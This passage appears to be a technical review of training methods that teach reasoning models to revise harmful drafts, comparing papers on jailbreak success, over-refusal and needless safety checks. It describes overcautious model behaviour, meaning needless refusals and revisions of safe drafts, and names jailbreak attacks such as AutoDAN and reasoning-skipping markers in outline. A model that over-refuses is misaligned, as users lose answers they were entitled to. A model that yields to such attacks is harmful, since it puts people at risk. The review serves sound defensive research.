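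The drawback is easier to see in the length of the replies. On MT-Bench conversations, Llama-3-8B averaged 135 tokens per reply after conventional safety fine-tuning and DPO, and 422 after SaRO. Qwen2-7B averaged 173 and 428. Most of the increase came from the warm-up, which teaches the model to reason before it answers, so it reflects all of the reasoning and not just needless corrections. Training the models to prefer earlier corrections shortened replies by 2% on Llama and 12% on Qwen.

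To shorten replies further, Mou and colleagues sampled five reasoned answers to each warm-up question and trained on the shortest. Average replies fell to 232 tokens for Llama and 235 for Qwen. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 13.75% to 18.65% for Llama and from 13.30% to 19.75% for Qwen, a bigger loss of safety than the paper's description suggests. The paper's figure of 35–70% for SaRO's overhead matches this shortened version. The standard version produced replies 2.5 to 3.1 times as long as conventional training did.

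### Preferring shorter reasoning on safe requests

DPO can also shorten the reasoning directly. For a safe request, the developer samples two responses with equally good answers and marks the one with shorter reasoning as chosen and the other as rejected. These pairs don't need a harmful response, so the developer can build them from requests that would never pass Zhang and colleagues' filter.

Reasoning can be short because it leaves out a pointless discussion of safety, but also because it skips a step in a calculation, and the preference pair rewards both. A developer who wants to target over-reflection can write a narrower pair by inserting a needless safety check into good reasoning and marking the original as chosen. The two responses are then identical up to the check, and the text after it should also be the same, for the reason given in the section on counter-pairs.

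Requests that only sound dangerous need more care. The reasoning about *Battlefield 3* is longer because it includes the thought that leads to the right answer. If the shorter response is a quick refusal, choosing by length alone would favor it. The developer therefore has to compare the answers first and use length only to choose between good ones. Preferring shorter reasoning is even riskier on harmful requests, because it could remove the check that stops the model from complying.

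### A safety check before the answer

Miao and colleagues always put the check between the reasoning and the answer. The model opens the check with a special tag, which is a trigger in the sense used here. In the check, the model considers whether the request is risky and whether its reasoning dealt with the risk, then writes guidance for the answer. On a safe request, the model should leave out the tag and go straight from the reasoning to the answer.

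The researchers first teach this by fine-tuning the model on 30,000 examples: 10,000 general requests, 10,000 harmful ones and 10,000 jailbreaks. The model being trained writes all of the responses. For a general request, the example is the model's own reasoning and answer. For a harmful request or jailbreak, the researchers show the model its first reasoning and instruct it to analyse the safety of that reasoning. They then join the first reasoning to the new check and answer, so the model is trained to recover from its own reasoning rather than another model's.

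This first reasoning may be harmful, so a developer who copies the method should leave it out of the loss, as Zhang and colleagues do with the harmful prefix during their warm-up.

Next comes DPO on 20,000 other jailbreak requests. The model writes four responses to each, which receive these scores:

| Final answer | Safety tag | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Present | w_a, plus 1 if the reasoning considers safety well enough and 1 if the check is thorough |
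| Safe | Absent | w_b |
| Unsafe | Present | w_c |
| Unsafe | Absent | 0 |

The constants satisfy w_a > w_b > w_c > 0. If the best and worst scores for a request differ by at least a set amount, the researchers use the best response as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one. Otherwise, they drop the request.

These pairs differ from the reset-token pairs in two ways. First, the model samples each response from the beginning, so the two responses in a pair may have little or no text in common, and DPO acts on the reasoning as well as on the check and the answer. Second, none of the pairs penalises an unnecessary tag, because every request is a jailbreak and a safe answer with the tag is always preferred to a safe answer without it. Only the 10,000 general examples from fine-tuning teach the model to leave the tag out.

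Miao and colleagues tested four reasoning models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They compared their method with Star1, which fine-tunes on 1,000 carefully checked safety examples, and SafePath, which trains a model to start its reasoning about a harmful request with a short safety phrase. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (%) | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (%) |
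|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 16.22 | 27.21 | 3.50 |
| Star1 | 10.26 | 22.75 | 5.10 |
| SafePath | 10.72 | 19.95 | 7.00 |
| Safety tag, fine-tuning only | 5.70 | 11.71 | 4.20 |
| Safety tag, then DPO | 3.63 | 7.79 | 3.60 |

The method made the models much safer and hardly changed how often they refused safe prompts. The four original models refused 35 times in 1,000 answers to XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and the final models refused 36 times. Refusals fell on both 8-billion-parameter models and rose on both larger ones, by about four prompts each.

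DPO helped some models far more than others. On WildJailbreak, it reduced successful attacks on R1-Llama-70B from 9.95% to 1.45%, but on Qwen3-32B only from 27.15% to 27.10%. General ability barely changed after either stage. The paper reports that SafePath lowered general ability from 0.765 to 0.684, but the SafePath scores it lists for individual models average about 0.735, so the drop was smaller than reported.

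### How often the tag appeared

Miao and colleagues also found that the models produced the tag in nearly all responses to harmful requests and jailbreaks, almost never in tests of general ability, and occasionally on XSTest's safe prompts. In those last cases, the models generally concluded that the request was harmless and answered it, so the needless check usually just made the response longer.

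This result is better than the pairs alone would suggest. One possible reason is that the model produces or omits the tag only after writing all of its reasoning, which is much better evidence than the first few words of an answer. Fine-tuning also included 10,000 cases in which the answer directly follows the reasoning. The near-zero rate in the general tests is less impressive, because those tests cover science questions, reading comprehension and common sense, and Zhang and colleagues' models hardly ever reset on such tasks either.

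The high rate on harmful requests probably includes many checks that follow reasoning that would have ended in a safe answer anyway, since the original models already answered about 84% of the openly harmful requests safely. Such checks are technically over-reflection, but they are short and delay only a refusal, so an operator may accept them.

After DPO, responses to harmful requests were only slightly longer than the original model's, responses to jailbreaks were clearly shorter, and responses to general and XSTest prompts stayed about the same length. For harmful requests and jailbreaks, the researchers measured only safe responses, because a refusal is naturally shorter than a detailed harmful answer. But the original model answered fewer jailbreaks safely, probably the easier ones, so the two averages may come from different sets of requests. Comparing only requests that both models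 answered safely would avoid this problem.

### A token for self-reflection

In *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use a special token that a reasoning model can produce during generation to reflect on what it has written and recover from harmful output. It serves a similar purpose to the reset token. According to the abstract, the method lowered HCR, a safety measure that the abstract does not spell out, from 13.8% to 4.1%.

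That is a reduction of about 70%, but it can't be compared with the attack success rates of other methods without a definition of HCR. The abstract also claims better helpfulness and resistance to several attacks, including one designed to defeat the method. It gives no figures for these claims, doesn't describe the preference pairs and doesn't report how often the model reflects needlessly, so the claims are weaker evidence than the results for SaRO or the safety tag.

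### Weighting the reasoning and the answer separately

Ordinary DPO applies one preference label to the whole response, even when only the reasoning or only the answer is at fault. Hu and colleagues change the loss so that training concentrates on the faulty part. They start with a model fine-tuned to reason before it answers, on both safety-related and general requests. The model writes several responses to each of a set of harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, and another language model scores the reasoning, the answer and the full response for harmfulness. If the full-response scores of two responses differ by more than a threshold, the less harmful response is chosen and the other rejected.

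Let d_r be the harm score of the chosen reasoning minus that of the rejected reasoning, and d_a the same difference for the answers. The weights and the loss are:

w_r = d_r / (d_r + d_a)

w_a = d_a / (d_r + d_a)

L = w_r L_r + w_a L_a

Here w_a is the weight of the answer, not Miao and colleagues' constant. L_r is the DPO loss on the reasoning tokens alone, and L_a is the same loss on the answer tokens. The table gives worked examples for four invented pairs, with harm scored from 1 (none) to 5.

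| Reasoning score, rejected → chosen | Answer score, rejected → chosen | w_r | w_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 5 → 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 → 1 | 5 → 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 5 → 1 | −0.33 | 1.33 |

In the first row, the reasoning was sound in both responses, so training corrects only the answer, as intended.

The last row shows a problem with the formula as written. The chosen response has the better answer but slightly worse reasoning, so w_r is negative and training favours the rejected reasoning. That direction is right, since the rejected reasoning is less harmful, but a negated DPO loss has no lower limit and pushes harder as the gap widens, instead of easing off. The formula also divides by zero if d_r and d_a cancel exactly. A developer could avoid both problems by dropping such pairs or setting negative weights to zero.

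Separate losses could also help with counter-pairs whose rejected response has both a needless reset and an unsafe ending. If the reset and the text after it had separate losses, learning to avoid the unsafe ending would no longer weaken the training signal against the reset. Hu and colleagues split responses only into reasoning and answer, so this use is untested.

### What the separate weights achieved

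Hu and colleagues used harmful requests from SorryBench, which covers 44 categories of harm, and disguised them with 20 kinds of jailbreak. They measured general ability on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Attacks: fine-tuned (%) | Attacks: DPO (%) | Attacks: weighted DPO (%) | MMLU: DPO (%) | MMLU: weighted DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.57 | 9.11 | 3.41 | 41.45 | 45.23 |
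| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.60 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 50.64 | 48.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.42 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 57.98 | 58.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.57 | 3.78 | 0.91 | 41.45 | 54.70 |

Weighted DPO had the lowest attack success rate on every model, but ordinary DPO had already reduced it to about 1% on two of the four. The larger gains on Llama-2 and Mistral come mostly from requests translated into other languages, where the rate fell from 26.4% to 4.1% on Llama-2 and from 13.4% to 1.7% on Mistral.

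The MMLU scores are harder to trust. The paper reports the same score (41.45%) and the same standard deviation (12.55%) for Llama-2 and Mistral after ordinary DPO. Two different models are unlikely to match that closely, so one of the entries may be a copying mistake. If Mistral's is wrong, so is the most striking evidence that ordinary DPO damages general ability. On Llama-3.2-3B, weighted DPO did worse on MMLU than ordinary DPO.

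The main results do not include a test of over-refusal, and MMLU would hardly reveal it because few exam questions sound dangerous. The preference pairs contain only harmful prompts, so protecting safe requests depends on the general examples in the fine-tuning stage. The model is also designed to reason before every answer, but the main results omit the length of that reasoning.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues saved time by reusing the pairs built with Llama-2-7B to train the other three models. The attack rates were low, but two to three times as high as when each model was trained on pairs from its own responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rate was 1.69% instead of 0.81%. This suggests that it is worth sampling the pairs from the model being trained.

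The learning rate mattered even more. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best value was 1 × 10⁻⁶. At five times that rate, attacks succeeded 6.9% of the time instead of 0.6%, and MMLU accuracy fell to 26%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions.

They also tried an attack that adds an end-of-reasoning marker to the prompt so that the model skips its reasoning. They report that the model stayed safe, so its safe answers don't seem to depend entirely on reasoning first.

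### How the methods compare

| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response | Protection for safe requests | Over-refusal tested? | Needless reflection counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Sound reasoning or an earlier correction | A later correction or none | General helpfulness pairs | Yes, on XSTest | Only reflection in general |
| Miao and colleagues | Best-scoring of four, ideally safe with a tag | Worst-scoring of four | General examples without the tag | Yes, on XSTest | Yes, as the tag rate on safe prompts |
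| Hu and colleagues | Less harmful response | More harmful response | General examples in fine-tuning | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
| Huang and colleagues | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | Helpfulness claimed, no figures | No figure given |

These methods cannot be ranked by their attack success rates because the studies used different models, attacks and judges. Hu and colleagues also count harmful text anywhere in a response, including the reasoning, while Miao and colleagues picked a classifier for its accuracy on final answers.

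Only Miao and colleagues report something close to a rate of over-reflection on safe requests. The rate is easy to measure in their design because the check has its own tag. SaRO's reflections begin with ordinary words, so a person or another model has to read the reasoning to find them. But the tag rate does not show which checks changed the answer. A developer could find out by stopping the model at the end of its reasoning and generating the answer twice, once normally and once with the tag blocked. If both answers are safe and equally helpful, the check was unnecessary.

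## Measuring harm reduction and over-reflection

Developers have to test harmful and safe drafts separately, because a single safety score cannot show whether a model has learned when to revise.

### A test plan with four groups

| Group | Where to get the cases | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | Harmful openings inserted into the model's turn, plus harmful drafts the model writes itself | Revise and end with a safe answer |
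| Safe drafts to harmful requests | The model's own refusals | Finish the refusal |
| Ordinary requests | A sample of everyday use | Finish a useful answer |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench | Finish a useful answer |

Inserted openings and the model's own drafts need separate scores, because a model can handle one and not the other. After the warm-up, Zhang and colleagues' models reset after more than half of the inserted openings but hardly ever in their own drafts. When the model writes freely, the draft is the text before the trigger, or the whole answer if there is no trigger. A person or a classifier then reads the draft alongside the request and labels it.

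Combining the groups into one revision rate would hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model revises none of its answers to 1,000 ordinary requests, but 20 of its answers to 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The combined rate is under 2%, yet the model would interrupt one in five answers to people like the shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting.

For each case, the developer should also record whether the final answer is harmful, whether it is a refusal, and how many tokens the model wrote before the trigger. The token count measures how much text a needless revision wastes.

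### Three rates

missed-harm rate = harmful drafts left unrevised / all harmful drafts

needless-revision rate = safe drafts revised / all safe drafts

share of good answers lost = good answers that a revision replaced with a refusal or a worse answer / all good answers the model would have given without revising

The missed-harm rate leaves out drafts that the model revises into another harmful answer, so the developer should report these failed revisions as well. The needless-revision rate measures over-reflection. The share of good answers lost applies only to harmless requests, since a refusal is usually the right answer to harmful ones.

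To find good answers lost to revision, the developer can block the trigger and let the model continue the same draft, much like the test suggested for Miao and colleagues' safety tag. If the continuation is a useful answer but the actual response was a refusal, the revision lost a good answer. If the continuation turns harmful, the revision was useful even though the draft looked safe up to that point. Blocking the trigger works badly for words like "However", because good answers need them too.

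These rates exclude refusals that begin with the first word, so the developer should also compare the model's total refusals with those of a model trained on the same data without revision.

### Most revisions can be needless even when the rates look good

Harmful drafts are rare in ordinary use, so even a model that seldom revises safe drafts can make mostly needless revisions. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 drafts are harmful, and the model revises 90% of the harmful drafts and 0.5% of the safe ones. It makes 9 warranted revisions and about 50 needless ones, so only about 15% of its revisions are warranted.

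The share depends heavily on how many drafts are harmful:

| Harmful drafts in 10,000 | Needless-revision rate | Warranted revisions | Needless revisions | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 | 25 | 99% |

The last row gives the result expected from a test set with equal numbers of harmful and safe drafts. The model is the same as in the first row, but almost all its revisions now look justified. A developer should therefore measure the two error rates on test sets and use them to calculate the share of revisions that would be justified for the mix of requests the model will receive in use.

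In this example, most revisions would be warranted only if the needless-revision rate fell below 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,000 safe drafts with no revisions.

A low share of necessary revisions isn't necessarily a reason to reject the model. If the 50 needless revisions only delay an answer, 1 user in 200 waits a little longer, which seems acceptable for stopping 9 harmful answers. If one in five needless revisions ends in a refusal, 10 people lose a good answer, and it is harder to judge whether the benefit is worth it. The share matters more if an operator treats each trigger as a sign of misuse, because 85% of the flagged users would have received a safe draft.

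### What resets did for safety in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 1,033 harmful prompts from four public sets and used Llama Guard 2 to label the answers. They trained the comparison models with fine-tuning and DPO on the same data, but without resets. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers without and with resets.

| Test set | Prompts | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
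| AdvBench | 520 | 7.9 → 5.0 | 5.8 → 0.6 |
| MaliciousInstructions | 100 | 11.0 → 8.0 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 5.0 → 8.0 | 3.0 → 2.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 17.6 → 6.7 | 5.4 → 3.2 |
| All | 1,033 | 10.8 → 6.1 | 5.2 → 1.5 |

The number of unsafe answers fell from about 112 to 63 for Gemma and from 54 to 15 for Llama. The paper's abstract gives 6.1% as the Llama baseline, but in the results table 6.1% is Gemma's score with resets, so the abstract probably contains a mistake.

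The improvement was uneven across benchmarks. StrongREJECT accounts for 34 of the 49 unsafe answers that Gemma no longer gave, and AdvBench accounts for 27 of Llama's 39. Gemma did slightly worse on SimpleSafetyTests, but the difference was three answers and could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 both to build the reset pairs and to score the results. If it misses some kind of harm, the pairs don't teach the model to reset on that harm and the score doesn't count it. The comparison models also learned from data filtered by Llama Guard 2, which makes the comparison fairer, but only the reset models learned where the classifier first flags an answer as unsafe. A second classifier or a sample of human judgements would have been a useful check.

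They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, where Gemma's score fell from 5.20 to 4.96 out of 10 and Llama's rose from 6.68 to 7.12. They conclude that resets did not make the models less useful, and these scores are consistent with that. But MT-Bench is unlikely to reveal over-refusal, and they did not report a test for over-refusal.

Both models are small and date from 2024, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current ones.

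### What a 49.9% reset rate shows

On these prompts, Llama reset in 49.9% of its answers, or about 515 times. This figure counts resets from both harmful and safe drafts, so the needless-revision rate could be anywhere from zero, if every abandoned draft was harmful, to about half, if every one was safe. Finding the true rate requires a label for the text before each reset, and Zhang and colleagues report no such labels.

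The largest penalty tested on the reset token gives a better estimate of how many resets prevented an unsafe answer. It divides the odds of a reset by nearly 500 million, yet Llama's share of unsafe answers rose only from 1.5% to about 3%. That is about 15 more unsafe answers, compared with about 515 resets without the penalty. If the penalty removed nearly all of these resets, only about 3% of them had prevented an unsafe final answer.

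This comparison is more informative than one with the model trained without resets, because it uses the same model in both cases. It does not measure over-reflection exactly, because a draft can be harmful when the model resets even if the model might have turned to a refusal a sentence later with the reset blocked. Some resets may also have happened despite the penalty, where the model gave them a probability close to 1. Even so, most of the 515 resets were probably unnecessary.

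The same experiment suggests that resets account for less than half of Llama's improvement. With the penalty, about 3% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for the model trained without resets, possibly because the reset pairs also make harmful text less likely in the middle of an answer, which helps whether or not the model resets.

A high reset rate on harmful requests is weak evidence of how often the model resets on other requests. Zhang and colleagues' appendix reports a test on ordinary OpenAssistant conversations, in which resets caused a small delay and had almost no effect on throughput. The reset rate appears in a chart, but the text does not state it. The delay suggests that the rate was above zero. It might be higher on less familiar requests, because these conversations come from the same collection as the general training data. No test covers harmless requests that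 sound dangerous.

### The delay and the lost capacity

On the harmful prompts, resets made users wait an average of one second longer for the first word of the final answer. Useful tokens per second fell by about 12%. Zhang and colleagues measured both for Llama on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Only half of the answers included a reset, so those that did must have started about two seconds late. The smallest penalty the researchers tried on the reset token removed most of this slowdown.

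The one-second figure may be too low for a product that hides its drafts. The model can reset at any point, so the operator cannot know whether a word will be kept until the model has finished. Chat products often show an answer while the model is writing it, so they would sometimes have to delete a draft that the user has already begun to read. Holding back every answer until it is complete avoids this, but it delays all answers, including those with no reset.

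### Repeated sampling and attacks

The results above come from models that always picked the most probable token. Most products pick tokens partly at random, and sampling this way made the models without resets much less safe. The table shows the percentage of prompts that got an unsafe answer with random sampling.

| | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, resets | Llama, no resets | Llama, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
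| One answer per prompt | 25.2 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| At least one unsafe answer in ten | Over 80 | 39 | 66 | 16 |

Resets helped more under random sampling than in the main test. Random sampling can pick an unlucky word that starts an answer badly. One answer from a model with resets was also safer than the better of two answers from a model without them.

The figures for ten attempts are still high. A persistent user could get an unsafe answer from Llama on about one harmful prompt in six. If every prompt had the same 2.8% risk on each attempt, the figure for ten attempts would be about 25%, not 16%. The unsafe answers must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts, and a developer could look for what those prompts have in common and build more preference pairs from similar ones.

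Zhang and colleagues also tried four kinds of attack, including one they designed to defeat resets. The attacks succeeded 50% to 85% of the time against the models without resets. Resets cut the success rate by more than half in seven of the eight combinations of model and attack. The exception was AutoDAN on Gemma, where the rate fell from 82% to 60%. The attack designed to defeat resets was less effective than AutoDAN on both models. The researchers conclude that all the models are still far from adequately robust.

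Under AutoDAN, Llama also sometimes gave unsafe answers after resetting, which the overall rates don't show. It reset in 84.5% of these attempts, yet 37% of attempts ended in an unsafe answer. These add up to more than 100%, so in at least 21.5% of attempts the model must have reset and then given an unsafe answer. The general observation that text after a reset is almost always safe therefore doesn't hold under this attack. An evaluation that counted resets as successes would have missed these failures.

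An operator could avoid failed revisions by showing a fixed refusal after every reset, an option that Zhang and colleagues mention. The success rate of AutoDAN on Llama would then be at most 15.5%, the share of attempts with no reset. But every needless reset on a harmless request would lose the answer, where now it may only delay it, so this option is reasonable only if resets on harmless requests are very rare.

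### Scoring the first answer and the revised one separately

A safe final answer may have been safe from the start, or the model may have corrected a harmful first answer. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how different these two cases can be. They train models that read images and text to write reasoning, a first answer, a reflection on whether that answer follows a safety policy, and a revised answer. The user sees only the revised answer.

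The training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then scores the two answers separately. On safety data, a safe first answer earns 0.3 and a safe revised answer earns 1.0, in addition to a reward for following the format:

| First answer | Revised answer | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1.3 |
| Harmful | Safe | 1.0 |
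| Safe | Harmful | 0.3 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 0 |

The model therefore has some reason to be safe from the start but a much stronger one to end safely.

One of the tests, MML-Mirror, hides the harmful request in an image. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B model answered safely in 6.5% of cases, and the trained model did so in 97.0%. Weng and colleagues found that, on average across the categories of harm, fewer than 40% of the trained model's first answers were safe, compared with over 90% after reflection. Most of the safety on this test therefore came from revision.

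They made this comparison because earlier research had found that training on examples of reflection mostly improves a model's first attempt. In that case, the reflection adds length but corrects little. The final score alone would not distinguish a better first attempt from a successful correction.

The distinction also matters in use, because a user could receive harmful instructions if the model runs out of space before it finishes revising or if the software shows the first answer by mistake. A model that is safe from the start does not carry these risks.

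Even separate averages for the first and revised answers don't show how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose 40% of the first answers and 90% of the revised ones are safe. The model may have corrected 50% of all answers and made none harmful, or it may have corrected 60% and turned 10% from safe to harmful. A developer should therefore compare each first answer with its revision and count all four combinations in the table above.

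In this design, every answer goes through reflection and revision, so the needless-revision rate is 100%. One published example is a request for the steps to counterfeit money. The first answer is already a refusal with a warning about the legal consequences. According to the reflection, the answer contains no instructions but could emphasize the wider consequences more. The revised answer is a longer version of the same warning.

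The trained model's responses averaged 1,380 tokens on MML-Mirror, about three times the original model's 492. On another jailbreak test, responses grew from 194 to 978 tokens, about five times as long. The paper describes the overhead as about 1.3 to 1.5 times, but that is relative to other models trained to reason about safety.

Average scores on four general tests of images and mathematics barely changed, rising from 51.4% to 52.3% on the smaller model and falling from 60.9% to 60.2% on the larger one. The reward for general questions is zero if the model refuses, which should discourage over-refusal. But Weng and colleagues report no over-refusal benchmark, so it is unclear how the models treat harmless requests that look suspicious.

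### Where the over-refusal benchmarks stand

XSTest and OR-Bench remain in regular use in 2026. XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The most commonly used part of OR-Bench has 1,319 prompts, which one language model wrote and several others checked. The reinforcement learning method *Self-ReSET* was tested on XSTest.

These benchmarks reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks on a diffusion language model, which fills in its text over several passes. Two of the defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points. A classifier given only the prompt did not raise the XSTest rate, while one that used the response did. Revision also depends on judging the response, so it may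 carry the same risk, although the diffusion model works too differently to be sure.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They excluded four benchmarks as saturated, meaning that the best model scored hardly better than the middle one. Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench was among the four. OR-Bench also seems to measure over-refusal as intended, because its ranking of models resembled those from other over-refusal tests more than those from tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

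Benchmarks can pass this check and still be unable to separate the very best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses a stricter test, calling a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably distinguish the leading models. About half of the models Desai and colleagues tested came out before October 2024, and the best model can still outscore the middle one when the top five are tied.

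XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so it measures refusal rates imprecisely. If a model refuses 10 of them, its true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. Small differences between two revision models on XSTest are therefore usually meaningless unless the developer samples many answers or adds more prompts.

Desai and colleagues also found that models that refuse a larger share of harmful requests tend to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. A developer should therefore report a model's results on both the safe and unsafe halves of XSTest. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) does this and finds, for example, that a model trained on one fixed refusal declined 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones.

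Scores from different papers are often hard to compare because the papers use different prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 safe prompts from XSTest and a manually filtered set of 962 from OR-Bench. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used all 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 1,319 from OR-Bench. It also used those 250 XSTest prompts as training data, so its XSTest score can't show how well the method works on new requests. Its results on the other four over-refusal benchmarks are better evidence of that. Building counter-pairs from XSTest would create the same problem.

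Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are detected. Some papers search for typical phrases such as "I cannot", while others ask a language model to judge. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* uses a judge because a polite explanation that steers the user elsewhere is still a refusal, even without the usual phrases. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses OR-Bench's three labels: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* argues that a safety classifier is the wrong tool for detecting refusals, but also tested one on several Gemma models, where it usually measured less over-refusal than a phrase search did.

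In Desai and colleagues' data, two benchmarks tended to rank models more alike if both used a language model as judge. This predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. Evaluators therefore have reason to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a sample of answers.

Searching for refusal phrases is less reliable when a model revises its answers. A hidden draft may contain "I cannot" even though the final answer is helpful, so the search should cover only the text that the user sees. When corrections are visible, the same phrase can appear after three useful paragraphs, so finding it doesn't show whether the user got what they needed.

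Neither benchmark was designed to measure over-reflection, but a developer can measure it with the same prompts by recording whether the trigger appears in each response, as Miao and colleagues did with their safety tag. For rarer triggers, XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to confirm a low rate of needless revision.

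## Using reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang and colleagues object to fixed data because a developer who builds preference pairs before training has to guess which mistakes the model will make. They are a different group from the one that introduced the reset token.

The draft in a fixed pair may contain mistakes the model would not make, and the correction may use wording the model would not produce. Reinforcement learning can address both problems because the model learns from text it has just written.

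Earlier results give the objection some support. Hu and colleagues' models were safer when they learned from their own responses than when they learned from another model's. But training on fixed pairs does carry over to a model's own drafts to some extent, since DPO on pairs built from an existing dataset made the reset-token models reset far more often while writing theirs.

### What replaces the pair

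The five methods below share a basic procedure. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The usual formula for how much better an answer is than the rest of its group is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Suppose a model continues a harmful opening 16 times, and a safe ending scores 1 and a harmful one 0. If 4 of the 16 end safely, each safe ending gets an A of about 1.7 and each harmful one gets about −0.6. If only one ends safely, its A is about 3.9, so rare successes have a large influence. If all 16 end safely or all end harmfully, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that opening.

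### Recovering from the model's own mistakes

During training, Self-ReSET uses its classifier to extract harmful openings from the model's reasoning, and it stores the latest 256. Training starts from stored openings when there are any and from plain prompts otherwise. Self-ReSET never takes new openings from answers that began with a stored one, so mistakes do not build on earlier mistakes.

The reward is 1 for a safe answer to a harmful prompt or a safe, non-refusing answer to a benign one, and 0 for anything else. Half of the 3,000 training prompts are benign. This setup discourages over-refusal but not over-reflection, because a model that needlessly interrupts sound reasoning and then helps still gets the full reward.

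Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with ordinary reinforcement learning from plain prompts and with their own reproduction of RECAP, a method that uses fixed openings. Each cell shows the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks handled safely, followed by the percentage of safe XSTest prompts answered.

| Model | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Fixed openings | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
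| R1-Qwen-7B | 48.1 / 91.2 | 70.5 / 95.2 | 74.9 / 94.0 | 91.3 / 96.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 48.8 / 96.4 | 87.8 / 91.2 | 93.0 / 94.4 | 94.6 / 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 / 98.8 | 82.8 / 98.5 | 80.2 / 96.2 | 95.1 / 96.4 |

Self-ReSET was the safest on all three models. Over-refusal rose on Qwen3-8B, from 1.2% to 3.6% of the safe prompts, but fell on the other two models.

The researchers also inserted harmful reasoning of various lengths that the models had written themselves. Qwen3-8B recovered in 87.7% of cases after 50 tokens and 81.1% after a complete piece of harmful reasoning, while R1-Qwen-7B dropped from 74.8% to 39.7%. The researchers describe recovery as stable at every length, which is roughly true of Qwen3-8B but not of R1-Qwen-7B. Both did much better than the models trained on fixed openings, which recovered in 40.6% and 14.5% of cases after the complete reasoning.

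The classifier that picks the openings is less reliable than the paper suggests. The reported error counts for 2,935 partial pieces of reasoning imply that it flagged roughly 30% of those GPT-4o judged safe (104 of about 340) and missed about a third of those GPT-4o judged unsafe. The paper bases its conclusion that false alarms are rare on the finding that 94.2% of the flagged samples were unsafe, but that share is high partly because nearly nine in ten of all the samples were unsafe.

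Safe drafts wrongly flagged as harmful should do less damage here than in a preference pair, which would reward the model for breaking off the draft. Self-ReSET only starts the model from the draft and scores the final answer, so the model can continue the draft and still earn full reward. If the prompt is benign, a refusal earns no reward.

### Correcting too much caution as well as harm

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first tested how easily a bad start to its reasoning misleads a model. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models and made the other four continue from there. On average, the share of harmful requests these four handled safely fell from 58% to 37%.

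Their method, RECAP, trains models to recover from bad starts of two kinds:

- For harmful prompts, R1-Qwen-7B writes the opening. The researchers sample five pieces of reasoning, use a safety classifier to find an unsafe one, and keep its first 500 words.
- For benign prompts, a version of the same model that they have fine-tuned to refuse too much writes the opening.

Half of the safety-related prompts get such an opening. Training excludes the opening's tokens, as the warm-up excludes the harmful prefix. One scorer rates the safety of answers to harmful prompts, and another gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully the model helps with benign prompts.

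One RECAP example is the programmer's question about killing a Python process. The reasoning begins with a statement that the model should refuse. An ordinarily trained model then refuses, while the RECAP model changes direction and explains how to stop the process. This revision is useful even though the draft contains no harm. Unlike counter-pairs, which need helpful drafts, RECAP can learn from an unhelpful one.

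Peng and colleagues also compared RECAP with the reset-token method, which uses supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The results for R1-Llama-8B are the closest thing here to a direct comparison between fixed pairs and reinforcement learning.

| Training | Harmful requests handled safely after inserted reasoning (%) | WildJailbreak attacks handled safely (%) | XSTest helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
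| None | 45.05 | 24.40 | 90.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 79.23 | 72.90 | 78.00 |
| Reset token with DPO | 67.51 | 74.00 | 75.00 |
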